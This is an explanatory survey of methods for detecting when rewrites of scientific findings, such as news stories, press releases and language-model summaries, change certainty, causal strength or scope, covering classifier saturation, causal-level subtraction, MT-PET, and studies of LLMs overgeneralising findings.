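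Some aspects of certainty affect the overall impression more than others. Findings that are uncertain about a probability or a suggestion have much lower overall certainty ratings, while those uncertain about a number or an extent have only slightly lower ones. Changing "approximately 250" to "250" therefore makes a sentence more certain about the number, but most readers would probably not find the whole sentence much more certain.

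Pei and Jurgens used these models to examine several hundred thousand findings. Abstracts in lower-impact journals sounded the most certain, and certainty rose with the number of authors. Neither pattern appeared in news stories about the papers.

The news versions of matched findings scored lower for overall certainty than the abstracts, but by only 0.03 points on the six-point scale after adjusting for factors such as field and sentence length. They were more often uncertain about numbers, extents and probabilities. For example, one abstract said that being bullied "increases the risk" of parasomnias (sleep disorders such as sleepwalking), while the news version said that it "may increase the risk". Pei and Jurgens suggest that journalists are replacing exact figures with words like "roughly" to suit their readers.

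A difference that small could easily come from how they extracted the findings. In news stories, they searched for phrases such as "found that" and "suggests that" and kept only the words that followed. In abstracts, they kept the whole sentence. "The study suggests that walking prevents falls" would become "walking prevents falls" if it came from the news, but would keep its hedge if it came from an abstract. They also removed assertive phrases such as "showed that" only from the news stories, so the procedure could have moved the average in either direction. It makes any comparison of framing between the two sources particularly doubtful.

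### Turning three probabilities into one score

To measure a shift in certainty with a classifier of this kind, we need to turn its probabilities into one number. Belem and colleagues use

C = P(certain) − P(uncertain)

which runs from −1 to 1. The shift from source to output can therefore be anywhere from −2 to 2.

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for a source and its rewrite:

| | Uncertain | Not present | Certain | C |
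|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Output | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The shift is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so the rewrite sounds more certain. A score based on P(certain) alone would show no change, because that probability is 0.1 in both rows.

A C score of 0 is ambiguous because the formula produces it both when a sentence clearly doesn't mention the aspect and when the classifier splits its probability evenly between "certain" and "uncertain".

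A more basic problem is that P(certain) estimates how likely it is that "certain" is the right label, not how much certainty a sentence expresses. Similarly, a program that estimates the probability that people would call a day hot would give nearly 1 for both a 35°C day and a 45°C day, so the difference between the scores would be close to zero despite the 10°C gap. The program could be excellent at sorting days into hot and not hot and still be useless for comparing the temperatures of very hot days.

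### A test with known answers

Belem and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier on sentence pairs where they knew the direction of the shift. One was Pei and Jurgens's aspect model. They used four of its aspects and left out condition and suggestion because the model is weaker on them.

The other was a classifier of overall certainty trained on the labels of Wührl and colleagues. The original classifier was not publicly available, so Belem and colleagues fine-tuned SciBERT on the same data. They merged the two lowest of the four certainty levels, leaving *uncertain*, *somewhat certain* and *certain*. They trained 80 versions and kept the one whose predictions best matched the test labels. It is right 61% of the time, compared with 42% for always answering "certain", and its macro F1 is 0.60. Choosing a model by its test score inflates that score somewhat, but the F1 is close to the 0.53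 and 0.59 that Wührl and colleagues reported for their own two classifiers.

For the test pairs, Belem and colleagues took 400 findings from SPICED, the collection of matched scientific findings described in the previous section. They chose findings that they had not used in their main experiments and removed incomplete sentences. Then they had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit each finding as lightly as possible, changing only the wording that conveyed how certain its main claim was. This produced three control sets:

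- **Same certainty:** the rewrite should sound as certain as the original.
- **Less certain:** the edit weakens the claim, for example by replacing "showed" or "is" with "may" or "could".
- **More certain:** the edit strengthens it, for example by adding "clearly" or replacing "suggests" with "confirms".

Belem and colleagues checked the edits in several ways. Every rewrite had the same number of sentences as its original. The median edit added, removed or replaced three or four words in the less-certain set and two in the more-certain set. Using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, they found that most pairs were nearly identical in content. They discarded the few that were not, leaving 790 less-certain pairs and 786 more-certain ones.

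Three of them also labelled 150 pairs by hand. They agreed well on the less-certain and more-certain sets (kappa of about 0.74) but poorly on the same-certainty set (about 0.22). Evidently, people find it easier to recognise a deliberate shift in certainty than to confirm that there was none.

The table gives the median shift in C for the overall classifier and for the two aspects that best detected a drop.

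| Classifier | Less-certain set | More-certain set |
|---|---|---|
| Overall certainty | −1.03 | 0.04 |
| Framing (Pei and Jurgens) | −0.75 | about 0 |
| Probability (Pei and Jurgens) | −1.93 | about 0 |

The classifiers' scores changed clearly for most losses of certainty but barely for the typical gain. Belem and colleagues found much the same with a version of the overall classifier designed to respect the order of the three levels. They also tried scoring the framing and other aspects by P(certain) alone, which failed on the more-certain set as well.

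The overall classifier's median gain on the strengthened sentences was 0.04, so at least half of them moved in the right direction. But on a scale that allows shifts of 2, a gain this small is useful only if harmless rewording moves the score by less. We can't tell whether it does, because the reported shifts cover only the less-certain and more-certain sets, not the same-certainty set.

### Why the scores saturate

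In one example, the framing classifier gives a hedged sentence a score so high that strengthening the claim barely raises it. The original says that the findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in SMA, a muscle-wasting disease, and its P(certain) is 0.997. The rewrite says that the findings "strongly support" the same conclusion, and its P(certain) is 0.999.

With P(certain) at 0.997, the other two classes share the remaining 0.003, so C for the original is at least 0.994. Since C cannot exceed 1, no rewrite could raise it by more than 0.006. Belem and colleagues call this problem saturation, meaning that the classifier scores so many sentences so high that it has almost no room to show an increase.

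The set of labels is part of the cause. If "certain" is the highest class, training never rewards a classifier for separating a firm statement from an emphatic one. This explains another of the examples, in which changing the already firm "demonstrate" to "definitively prove" raised P(certain) only from 0.989 to 0.998.

This doesn't fully explain the score for the sentence about SMA. The original used "suggested", which is a hedge, so it could have become more certain, but the framing classifier still gave it the highest score. Perhaps the labellers treated "these findings suggest" as a routine way to report a result. Belem and colleagues think the training data may not show the effect of such words well enough. A classifier that already scores "suggest" as certain cannot detect a change from "suggest" to "confirm".

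These classifiers miss gains in certainty that start near the top of their scale, and most of the findings in the more-certain set seem to have started there. They score each text alone, so swapping the source and the output only reverses the sign of the shift. A classifier that gives −1.03 when an edit adds a hedge must give +1.03 when an edit removes the same hedge, so it can detect gains that start from a sentence it scores as uncertain. The averages support this reading. For framing and probability, the mean shift in the more-certain set was above 0.14 although the median was about zero, so a minority of pairs must have risen considerably.

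### Where the failure matters

Saturation is most harmful when we are looking for overstatement. Most scientific findings already sound fairly certain, and rewriters often strengthen them. For example, when Gemini 3.1 paraphrased "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact", it changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". A classifier that scores both versions near 1 will not detect the overstatement.

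A classifier that detects losses of certainty more reliably than gains will also misrepresent the balance between them. Suppose a model makes 30 of 100 sentences more certain and 30 less certain. If the classifier detects 80% of the losses and 40% of the gains, it will count 24 losses and 12 gains. The model will appear to understate its sources twice as often as it overstates them, although it does both equally often. If Pei and Jurgens's overall model has the same weakness, it could also have contributed to their finding that news is slightly less certain than abstracts. Belem and colleagues did not test that model, so this is only a possibility.

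The classifiers are more useful for checking whether a rewrite keeps a clear hedge from its source. Even then, they can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. In one radiology example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size". The rewrite dropped "appears", but the overall classifier registered no change.

On ordinary rewrites, which mix hedged and unhedged sources, the overall classifier does better than its results on the control sets might suggest. Belem and colleagues asked people to compare 240 findings with versions written by language models. The classifier's rank correlation with the consensus was about 0.31, close to the average individual's 0.34, though people often disagree on this task. Most of Pei and Jurgens's aspect scores had correlations near or below zero, so none of them should be used to measure overall certainty.

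The overall classifier can also be good enough for comparing large groups of texts. Belem and colleagues used it to repeat their measurements of how often five language models change the certainty of scientific findings. For paraphrases, it found changes in 25% to 36% of cases, while the LLM judge they used for their main results found 38% to 64%. But both methods found more changes in news-style rewrites than in paraphrases for every model, and both put the same models first and last for news rewriting. (They repeated the measurements on radiology sentences as well, but they had used the same classifier to select those sentences, which makes that check less independent.)

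A larger sample does not remove the saturation, because the classifier will still miss most gains in certainty. Comparisons between groups are safer than absolute rates because the same error affects both groups, but only if the groups are written in similar ways. Wührl and colleagues applied their classifier to 72,032 pairs of paper findings and tweets, and it scored the vast majority of the tweets as more certain than the papers. The effect was weaker in news. When people labelled the smaller set of pairs, certainty rose in about a third of both tweets and news findings. The tweets in the larger sample may have been bolder than those in the smaller one, or the classifier may treat short, plain sentences, which are common in tweets, as certain.

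### Possible repairs

The simplest fix would be to compare odds instead of probabilities. When "demonstrate" became "definitively prove", P(certain) rose by only 0.009, but the odds of the "certain" class rose from about 87 to 1 to about 419 to 1. However, probabilities this close to 1 are often unreliable, and a rewording that leaves the certainty unchanged might multiply the odds just as much. A developer could check this on the same-certainty set.

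Adding levels above "certain" to the labels would address the cause more directly. But labellers already struggle to agree on four levels, and a finer scale would probably reduce agreement further.

Training on pairs avoids the need for levels. Each training example is then two versions of a claim, labelled only with which one sounds more certain. A developer can still train a model that scores one text at a time, by giving each text a score s with no upper limit and using the difference to predict the label:

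P(A sounds more certain than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training on the SMA pair would push the score for "strongly support" above the score for "suggested", however high "suggested" already scored. Belem and colleagues ranked 397 findings by certainty from an LLM's comparisons between them, using a version of this formula that allows for ties. Alternatively, the model could take both texts as input and predict the label directly, which would let it respond to a single added word. They leave training specialised pairwise classifiers to future work, and instead showed both texts to a general-purpose LLM, which recognised most of the gains in a sample from the same control sets.

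The control sets could supply about 1,500 training pairs in which the direction of the change in certainty is known. But a classifier trained only on them might learn little more than the edits GPT-5.1 and Gemini tend to make, such as inserting "definitely". Ordinary rewrites change far more than two or three words, and most of those changes have nothing to do with certainty. The training data would therefore also need many pairs that differ in wording but not in certainty, and Belem and colleagues found such pairs the hardest to agree on.

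James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) go further in *RIGOURATE* and train a model on claims together with their evidence. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers and retrieved the passages, tables and figures in each paper that bear on the claim. Eight language models then scored from 0 to 1 how far each claim went beyond that evidence, both with and without the paper's peer reviews. Fine-tuning on these scores made models better at detecting overstatement. Because the input includes the evidence, the model can in principle give the same confident sentence different scores in a paper with strong results and a paper with weak ones, which a classifier that reads only the sentence cannot do. Only two human evaluators checked the training scores, rating 30 claims each, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (an alpha of 0.62).

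## Detectors that compare causal language

A causal-language detector assigns each text a level of causal strength and compares the levels. This is a form of absolute scoring that uses a few named levels instead of a continuous score. Most of the work concerns observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. Such a study can show that regular walkers have fewer falls, but it cannot easily show that walking is the reason, because people who are already unsteady may walk less. A press release that says walking prevents falls therefore probably overstates the finding.

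### Four levels and a subtraction

*Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2019) used the four levels below. The cue words also come from that paper, except "can", which comes from a later version of the scheme.

| Value | Level | Typical cues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | None | More research on walking is needed. |
| 1 | Correlational | "associated with", "predictor", "at high risk of" | Walking is associated with fewer falls. |
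| 2 | Conditional causal | A causal verb with "may", "might", "appear to" or "probably" | Walking may reduce falls. |
| 3 | Direct causal | "increase", "reduce", "lead to", "contribute to", "effective in", "can" | Walking reduces falls. |

A detector subtracts the source's value from the output's value. A positive result means "exaggerates", zero means "same", and a negative result means "downplays". If the abstract says that walking is associated with fewer falls and the press release says that it reduces them, the result is 3 − 1 = 2, so the press release exaggerates. A press release saying that walking "may reduce" falls would get the same verdict, because the verdict depends only on the sign.

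Assigning the levels takes more than a search for cue words. Yu and colleagues' labellers chose "no relationship" for a sentence about whether a quick bedside assessment reliably determines frailty, because the sentence describes what a tool can do rather than how one variable affects another. They also used this label for remarks about a study's limitations and many statements about what the findings imply for practice.

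Two people labelled the sentences from 30 abstracts and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.98). One of them then labelled the rest and took doubtful cases to the team. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, on the 3,061 labelled conclusion sentences. On sentences held out from training, the model was 90% accurate and had a macro F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

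More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since accuracy levelled off at about 1,500 training sentences. Most of the remaining errors involved sentences that used causal words without reporting a causal finding. For example, a sentence that says nurses' training "is critical to achieving positive results" makes a recommendation but looks like a causal finding.

### Correlation to causation in 16,431 press releases

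Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, applied this approach to EurekAlert!, a site that distributes press releases to journalists. They matched 64,177 health press releases to their papers and used a separate classifier to pick out the observational studies. After they dropped papers whose abstracts had no marked conclusion, 16,431 pairs remained, dated from 2008 to October 2020.

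Press releases are written differently from abstracts, so the team also labelled 2,076 sentences from press releases and trained a second classifier on them. Its macro F1 was 0.87, or 0.89 when they added the sentences from abstracts to its training data at half weight.

These classifiers label sentences, but an exaggeration verdict concerns a whole press release. Yu and colleagues combined the labels as follows:

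1. They kept a paper only if its conclusion had at least one correlational sentence and no causal sentence, whether conditional or direct. This left 6,244 pairs.
2. If the press release's headline made a direct causal claim, they counted it as an exaggeration.
3. If the headline made no claim at all (one was simply "Brain Power"), they checked the first two sentences. They counted an exaggeration if both were direct causal, or if one was direct causal and the other made no claim.
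4. They counted every other press release as not exaggerating.

The rule gives priority to headlines because they attract readers, so exaggeration is more likely there and has more effect. This also avoids errors from the few opening sentences that use causal language to describe a study's background, such as "choking is a leading cause of injury among children". The rule is deliberately cautious, so it ignores both a change from a correlational claim to "may reduce" and a causal opening sentence under a correlational headline.

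The procedure found 1,391 exaggerations, which is 22% of the 6,244 press releases about correlational findings and about 8% of all 16,431 press releases. Among those about correlational findings, the rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journal publishers. The rate fell slightly after 2010, but did not show the sharp drop between 2014 and 2015 that the Cardiff team had found in British press releases.

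Yu and colleagues tested their classifiers on single sentences, but they did not test the whole procedure on pairs with expert labels. We can still check it roughly if we treat the rule as depending only on the headline and assume that the classifier does as well on headlines as on other sentences. The classifier's reported scores imply that it detects 92% of direct causal sentences and wrongly labels about 4.5% of other sentences as direct causal. A true exaggeration rate of about 20% would then produce the observed 22%, and about five in six flags would be correct. The overall rate therefore seems trustworthy, but anyone who used the flags to accuse particular press offices would accuse some wrongly.

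### Causal conclusions in 81,132 abstracts

The same classifier can measure how often scientists use causal language. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) merged its conditional causal and correlational levels and retrained it, because earlier experiments suggested that general readers struggle to tell the two apart. The resulting three-level classifier had a macro F1 of 0.89. They applied it to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts of observational studies and found a causal claim in 31.0%.

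That figure excludes conclusions with neither a causal nor a correlational claim. If we include them, the share with a causal claim is about 24%. The 2019 study found direct causal language in 32.4% of 28,217 abstracts, with a similar exclusion. The two results are close, but they aren't independent, because both classifiers learned from the same 3,061 sentences.

Wang and Yu's counting method probably raises their figure a little. They counted a conclusion as causal if the classifier labelled any of its sentences causal, and 70% of the conclusions had more than one sentence. In the 2019 tests, the classifier mislabelled 2.3% of the other sentences as direct causal. At that rate, a conclusion with three non-causal sentences would have a 7% chance of counting as causal. The causal sentences that the classifier misses lower the figure.

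Wang and Yu found more causal language among smaller teams and among authors who had published fewer observational studies, after adjusting for the journal, study design and topic. This suggests that word choice depends partly on who is writing. They did not assess the evidence behind the causal claims, so the finding doesn't show that any particular claim was unjustified.

### Labelling each text or judging the pair

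Wright and Augenstein used their benchmark of abstracts and press releases to compare two kinds of detector. One is the method described so far, which labels each sentence separately. The other gives the model both sentences at once and trains it to output "downplays", "same" or "exaggerates". Training the second kind requires matched pairs, and they had set aside only 100 for this.

Because they had so few examples, they adapted *pattern-exploiting training* (PET), which turns classification into filling in a blank. This suits RoBERTa, the language model they used, because it was already trained to predict missing words. Their version, *multi-task PET* (MT-PET), trains on both kinds of label and works in five steps.

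1. **Write the patterns.** For a pair, one pattern states what scientists claim and what reporters claim, and then ends "The reporters claims are", followed by a blank. The matching pattern for a single sentence ends "The claim strength is", also followed by a blank. There are two such sets of patterns.
2. **Choose words for the labels.** "Preliminary" in the blank stands for "downplays", "identical" for "same" and "mistaken" for "exaggerates". For causal strength, "estimated" stands for correlational, "cautious" for conditional causal and "proven" for direct causal. A program proposed several words for each label, and the researchers removed those that made no sense.
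3. **Train on both tasks.** Each set of patterns gets its own copy of RoBERTa. Every training step picks one of the two tasks at random and adjusts the model so that the words for the right label become more likely in the blank.
4. **Label new examples.** The trained models score examples that nobody has labelled. The method averages their scores, giving more weight to the models that were more accurate on the labelled examples before training. For the pair task, the new examples came from 7,741 abstracts and press releases, and another classifier first found the main conclusion in each text.
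5. **Train the final classifier.** A last model learns to reproduce these averaged scores. It learns from probabilities rather than single labels, so an example that the earlier models found doubtful does not become a firm "exaggerates".

Some of the words in the second step are questionable. The words for "exaggerates" included "wrong" and "lies", which describe false claims rather than claims stronger than their source.

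The table compares MT-PET with ordinary PET and with standard supervised training, which uses only the labelled examples. The scores are macro F1 for the final verdict on each pair. MT-PET also used the other task's examples, which were 200 sentences in the first row and 100 pairs in the other two.

| Main task | Labelled examples | Supervised | PET | MT-PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the pair | 100 pairs | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
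| Label each sentence | 200 sentences | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Label each sentence | 4,500 sentences | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

For direct judgement, supervised training scored barely above 0.25, the score for always answering "same", and the model mostly gave that answer. PET and MT-PET each added a large improvement. With separate labelling, MT-PET trained on only 200 sentences and 100 pairs came close to supervised training on 4,500 sentences.

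MT-PET's advantage over PET was small for separate labelling, and the exaggeration labels may not have been the reason for it. When Wright and Augenstein instead trained the PET model to fill in blanks in the text of the paired examples, without using their labels, it scored 0.58 with 200 sentences. Training on text similar to the test set seems to have helped as much as training with the labels.

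The first two MT-PET scores come from the same labelled data, so the ten-point gain in F1 is due to making separate labelling the main task. Wright and Augenstein caution that the benchmark's answers were computed by subtracting experts' strength labels, which favours a method that does the same. They add that a detector that labels separately can get a level wrong and still get the direction right. The comparison used only 100 training pairs, so it is weak evidence of how direct judgement would do with thousands.

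Even so, a second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A Simple Three-Step Approach for the Automatic Detection of Exaggerated Statements*, Patro and Baruah used the 2014 Cardiff data. Their system finds the phrase that connects the two variables in each text, such as "might be correlated to", classifies the strength of that phrase, and then compares the two strengths. On the four-level scale, it gave the correct difference for 68% of test pairs. Classifiers trained on about 1,300 whole pairs reached at most 51%.

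*Scientific Exaggeration Detector*, the model Wright and Augenstein released, labels one sentence at a time, so users have to compare the labels themselves.

### Why a good sentence classifier can be a weak detector

A verdict on a pair depends on two labels, and an error in either can make the verdict wrong. If a classifier labels 90% of sentences correctly and its errors on the two sentences are independent, both labels will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Exactly one will be wrong in 18% of pairs, and both will be wrong in 1%.

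A single wrong label is most likely to cause a wrong result when the rewrite is faithful. If both sentences are correlational and the classifier mislabels one, the labels differ and the detector reports a change that didn't happen. If the source is correlational and the output is direct causal, the classifier can mislabel the output as conditional causal and the detector will still correctly report an exaggeration.

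A more realistic calculation can use the full count of errors that Yu and colleagues published for their 2019 classifier. If errors are independent, the classifier would give different labels to the two sentences in 14% of pairs where both are correlational and 25% of pairs where both are direct causal. Half of these false differences would look like exaggerations. Given 1,000 correlational abstracts, 100 with a press release that makes a direct causal claim and 900 with one that stays correlational, the detector would flag 88 of the 100 real exaggerations and about 64 of the 900 faithful press releases. About 42% of its flags would be wrong, even though the classifier labels 90% of sentences correctly.

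A classifier's errors on real pairs are not fully independent, because two sentences about the same finding often share the awkward wording that confuses it. If it gives both sentences the same wrong label, the difference between the labels is still right. The table uses Patro and Baruah's results to show how much this helps. For one of their classifiers, it gives the accuracy on single sentences, the share of pairs in which both labels would be right if errors were independent, and the share of pairs for which the classifier actually got the difference right.

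| Levels on the scale | Single sentences | Both right if independent | Difference right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Four | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Accuracy on pairs is higher than independence predicts, but still 10 to 12 points below accuracy on sentences.

Compounding does not explain all of the weakness on Wright and Augenstein's benchmark. There, even the single-sentence labels had a macro F1 of only 0.63 to 0.67 after training on 4,500 sentences, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in Yu and colleagues' own tests. The benchmark includes other kinds of study, and Wright and Augenstein found its sentences by matching them to paraphrases of the main claims, so a label may not fit its sentence exactly. Its labels also differ in meaning from those in the training data, although both have four levels:

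| Wording | Yu and colleagues' training data | Wright and Augenstein's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| "can increase" | Direct causal | Conditional causal |
| "is not associated with" | Correlational | Lowest level |
| No relation mentioned | Lowest level | Left out |

If an abstract says that a drug "can reduce" pain and the press release says that it "reduces" pain, the benchmark counts this as an exaggeration. A classifier that has learned Yu and colleagues' labels perfectly will label the pair "same", because those labels put both sentences at the top level.

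This may partly explain the pattern of errors made by Wright and Augenstein's models. The models had the most trouble with pairs involving direct causal claims, especially when the other text was conditional, but also when both texts were direct causal. They did best when both texts were correlational, or when a press release exaggerated a correlational abstract. MT-PET helped most with the difficult causal pairs, particularly when a press release had weakened a causal claim. A detector of this kind is therefore better at finding correlations restated as causes than at finding causal claims that have dropped a "may".

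Negation causes other errors. Experts labelled a statement that a treatment "has little significant impact on" patients as denying any relation, but Patro and Baruah's system gave it the strongest causal level. The system also labelled "could be entirely independent of" as conditional causal, apparently because it had learned to associate "could be entirely" with a possible cause.

### Tests of general-purpose language models

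A general-purpose language model can assign causal labels from a written instruction, without thousands of training sentences, but early results were poor. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with smaller models on detecting causal relations in biomedical papers. The best prompting method, which combined a few worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, scored an F1 of 0.68. This was about the same as a simple classifier based on word counts, while a fine-tuned BioBERT scored 0.85. In 2025, Wang and Yu cited this comparison and another from 2023 as reasons to keep using their own classifier. Both comparisons are too old to show how current models would perform.

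*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested how well language models find causal relationships in passages from Wikipedia, news, and medical and scientific writing. The models generally did better when a passage had an explicit causal word than when it only implied a cause. GPT-4o was biased towards finding a causal relationship, while Falcon-40B, an older open model, was biased towards finding none.

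A bias towards the "causal" label would be especially harmful in a detector that labels each text separately. If the model gives a correlational abstract the strongest causal label, the detector will miss any exaggeration in the press release, because no label is higher. The certainty classifiers have a similar saturation problem. A developer could check for this bias by counting how many plainly correlational sentences the model labels as causal.

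*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives a model a statement followed by "This statement expresses a causal relationship:" and measures the probability the model assigns to each possible reply, rather than relying on the answer it writes. These probabilities could show a shift between two sentences even if the model would write the same answer for both. But the test set has only 100 statements, of which 18 are correlational, so one more mistake on those 18 raises their error rate by almost six percentage points. None of these tests had a model compare a source with its rewrite, so good results on them would still leave the problem of compounded error.

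### When causal wording is the wrong thing to measure

A text can use stronger causal language than its source without overstating the findings. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so a difference in outcomes between groups can justify a causal claim. If a trial's abstract says that treatment "was associated with" fewer deaths and the press release says that it "reduces" deaths, the detector will report an exaggeration, although the trial may well support the stronger verb. Yu and colleagues avoided most such cases by excluding trials before comparing the wording. A detector for general use would need a similar step.

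Wang and Yu describe a dispute over whether observational studies can justify causal language. One side would reserve it for randomised trials, a policy Wang and Yu associate with the medical journal *JAMA*, and the other thinks rigorous methods can justify it in observational research. In their data, causal language was least common in cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time, and most common in studies that followed people over time, so authors do seem to match their wording to the evidence to some extent. A detector may still have to assess a press release that adds a causal verb the paper's authors avoided out of caution or journal policy, even though their methods would support it.

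The modal verbs "can" and "may" are hard to place on any causal scale because each has more than one meaning. "Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding" states a well-established effect that occurs in some people. "This compound can slow ageing" may mean only that it did so once in mice. "May" can express doubt that an effect exists or warn that a known effect will not happen to everyone. How a scheme handles these words changes the results considerably. When the Cardiff team reanalysed its 2011 press releases with the correlational, ambiguous and conditional levels merged, the exaggeration rate fell from 33% to 19%. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber et al., 2022) instead estimates how strongly each common linking phrase implies a cause, which avoids forcing them into a few levels.

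Much overstatement involves no change in causal language. Medical researchers call reporting *spin* when it misleads readers about how well a treatment worked. Suppose a cancer trial fails on its primary end point, the outcome it was mainly designed to test, but finds less pain among treated patients. A conclusion that "the drug improved patients' wellbeing" uses causal language that the trial's design permits but leaves out the main result. If the press release repeats that conclusion, a causal-language detector will label the two texts "same".

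Researchers have begun to test directly how language models handle spin. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 250 cancer trials and recorded whether each trial had met its primary end point. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models that detected spin well were still influenced by it. Spin in an abstract made their assessments of the treatment more favourable, and by a larger margin than it did for human experts.

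When a summary gives advice, subtracting the source's level from the summary's can even give the wrong sign. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that patients with cardiovascular disease should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred approach. Suppose the source had said only that the diet was associated with fewer heart attacks. Under Yu and colleagues' scheme, a recommendation that states no relation between variables is level 0 and an association is level 1. The score is 0 − 1 = −1, so a detector would classify the summary as downplaying the finding, even though the summary turned it into medical advice.

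## Detecting conclusions that have been widened in scope

A rewrite can keep every hedge and causal verb from its source and still apply the finding to far more people. Certainty classifiers and causal-language detectors will then score the two texts the same. Researchers have mostly looked for this kind of widening in grammar.

### How a claim spreads while its hedges stay put

Take an invented result:

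> In the trial, 70% of the women over 65 who walked daily slept better.

A summary can widen it in three steps.

- **Past to present tense:** 70% of women over 65 who walk daily sleep better.
- **Quantified to generic:** Women over 65 who walk daily sleep better.
- **Description to recommendation:** Women over 65 should walk daily to sleep better.

The first step turns a count of participants into a statistic about all women of that age. The second removes the number and leaves a *generic*, a generalisation without a quantifier such as "most" or "70%". The third turns the generic into advice, which also depends on matters the trial may not have covered, such as injuries. Adding "may" to all four sentences would make them less certain, but each would still be broader than the one before.

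Generics are hard to interpret because the reader has to infer how many cases they cover. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGen*, contrast "ravens are black", which is true of most ravens, with "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of few ticks.

### 4,900 summaries from ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee used these three signals to compare scientific texts with summaries by language models. They took 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and some also produced 600 summaries of the full articles. The researchers chose the first four models in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025.

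Two experts labelled the texts by hand. They called a text "generalised" if it stated at least one result as a generic claim, in the present tense, or as a recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

The table gives the number of generalised summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 were generalised.

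| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

LLaMA 3.3 did worst. Its rate of generalised conclusions was 89%, compared with 20% for the abstracts, which makes a generalised conclusion about four and a half times as likely. The study reports that the odds were 39 times as high, but odds exaggerate the difference here.

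Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That is a generous reading for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalised conclusions. Its result (p = 0.064) is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's (p = 0.047), which they count as significant. Neither result meets the threshold of 0.025 that they set to allow for multiple tests.

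Experts had already summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, so the models could also be compared with people. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the frequencies. If half of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, which is only 1.66 times as many.

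The 4.85 also averages over very different results. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, whose lowest odds ratio was 2.1, while DeepSeek's was 29. The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA model. And the human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, so press officers might have done much worse. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. (That title turns a result about ten models into a present-tense generic about AI, so the coding rules would flag it.)

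Nobody seems to have repeated the study on later models, and newer models have replaced all ten that it tested, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Why asking for accuracy seemed to backfire

A prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to the way people think of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation.

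Their counts for the older models suggest that the accuracy prompt mainly changed the tense. GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced generics in 31 of its 200 summaries with either prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo introduced them in 51 with the simple prompt and 47 with the accuracy prompt. But with the accuracy prompt, shifts from past to present tense rose from 23 to 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 41 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo, and recommendations rose slightly. The published breakdown doesn't cover the newer models, where the effect was sometimes much larger. The study also tested only one wording of the accuracy prompt, so a more specific request, such as to keep the dose and the study population, might work better.

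### What the coding rules detect

A more basic problem is that the combined label, which the headline odds ratios use, measures little except tense. In the same breakdown, the number of overgeneralised summaries exactly equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every combination of older model and prompt. This is because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations nearly always are too, so a text with any of the three signals will almost always have a present-tense claim.

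Tense is a crude signal of scope, but a tense detector is easy to build because standard grammar software can identify the tense of a verb. This probably also helps explain why the coders agreed so well, whereas Wührl and colleagues' labellers, who had to judge which of two findings was more general, often disagreed.

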